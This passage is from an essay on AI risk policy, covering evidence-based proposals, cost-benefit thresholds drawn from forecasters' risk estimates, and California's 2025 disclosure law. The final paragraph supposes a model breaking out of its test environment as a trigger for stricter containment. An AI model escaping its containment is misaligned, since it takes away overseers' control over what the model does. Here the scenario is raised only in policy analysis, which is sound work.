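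In *Science* that year, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should follow evidence more closely and that governments should help create that evidence. Their proposals included encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who look for faults. So people who disagreed about how much proof a restriction needs could still support many of the same measures.

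The tournament estimates show why such measures can be justified despite a large disagreement about risk. Suppose, as before, that a measure would halve the risk. If it costs a thousandth of what it protects, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%, and both groups' medians, 3% and 0.38%, exceed that. At a hundredth, the threshold is 2%, and only the AI experts' median exceeds it. At a twentieth, the threshold is 10%, and neither median reaches it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rightly object to treating these medians as measurements, but a policy that makes sense across such a wide range doesn't depend on either median being accurate.

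Some measures are fairly undemanding, such as the law California passed in September 2025, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. For more demanding measures, a government can say in advance what evidence would trigger them. It might require stricter containment if independent testers find that a model can break out of its test environment. This gives the critics a definite test and gives people who fear a catastrophe a commitment to act on the result. The trigger has to occur well before the catastrophe, and choosing it requires an argument about systems that nobody has built.
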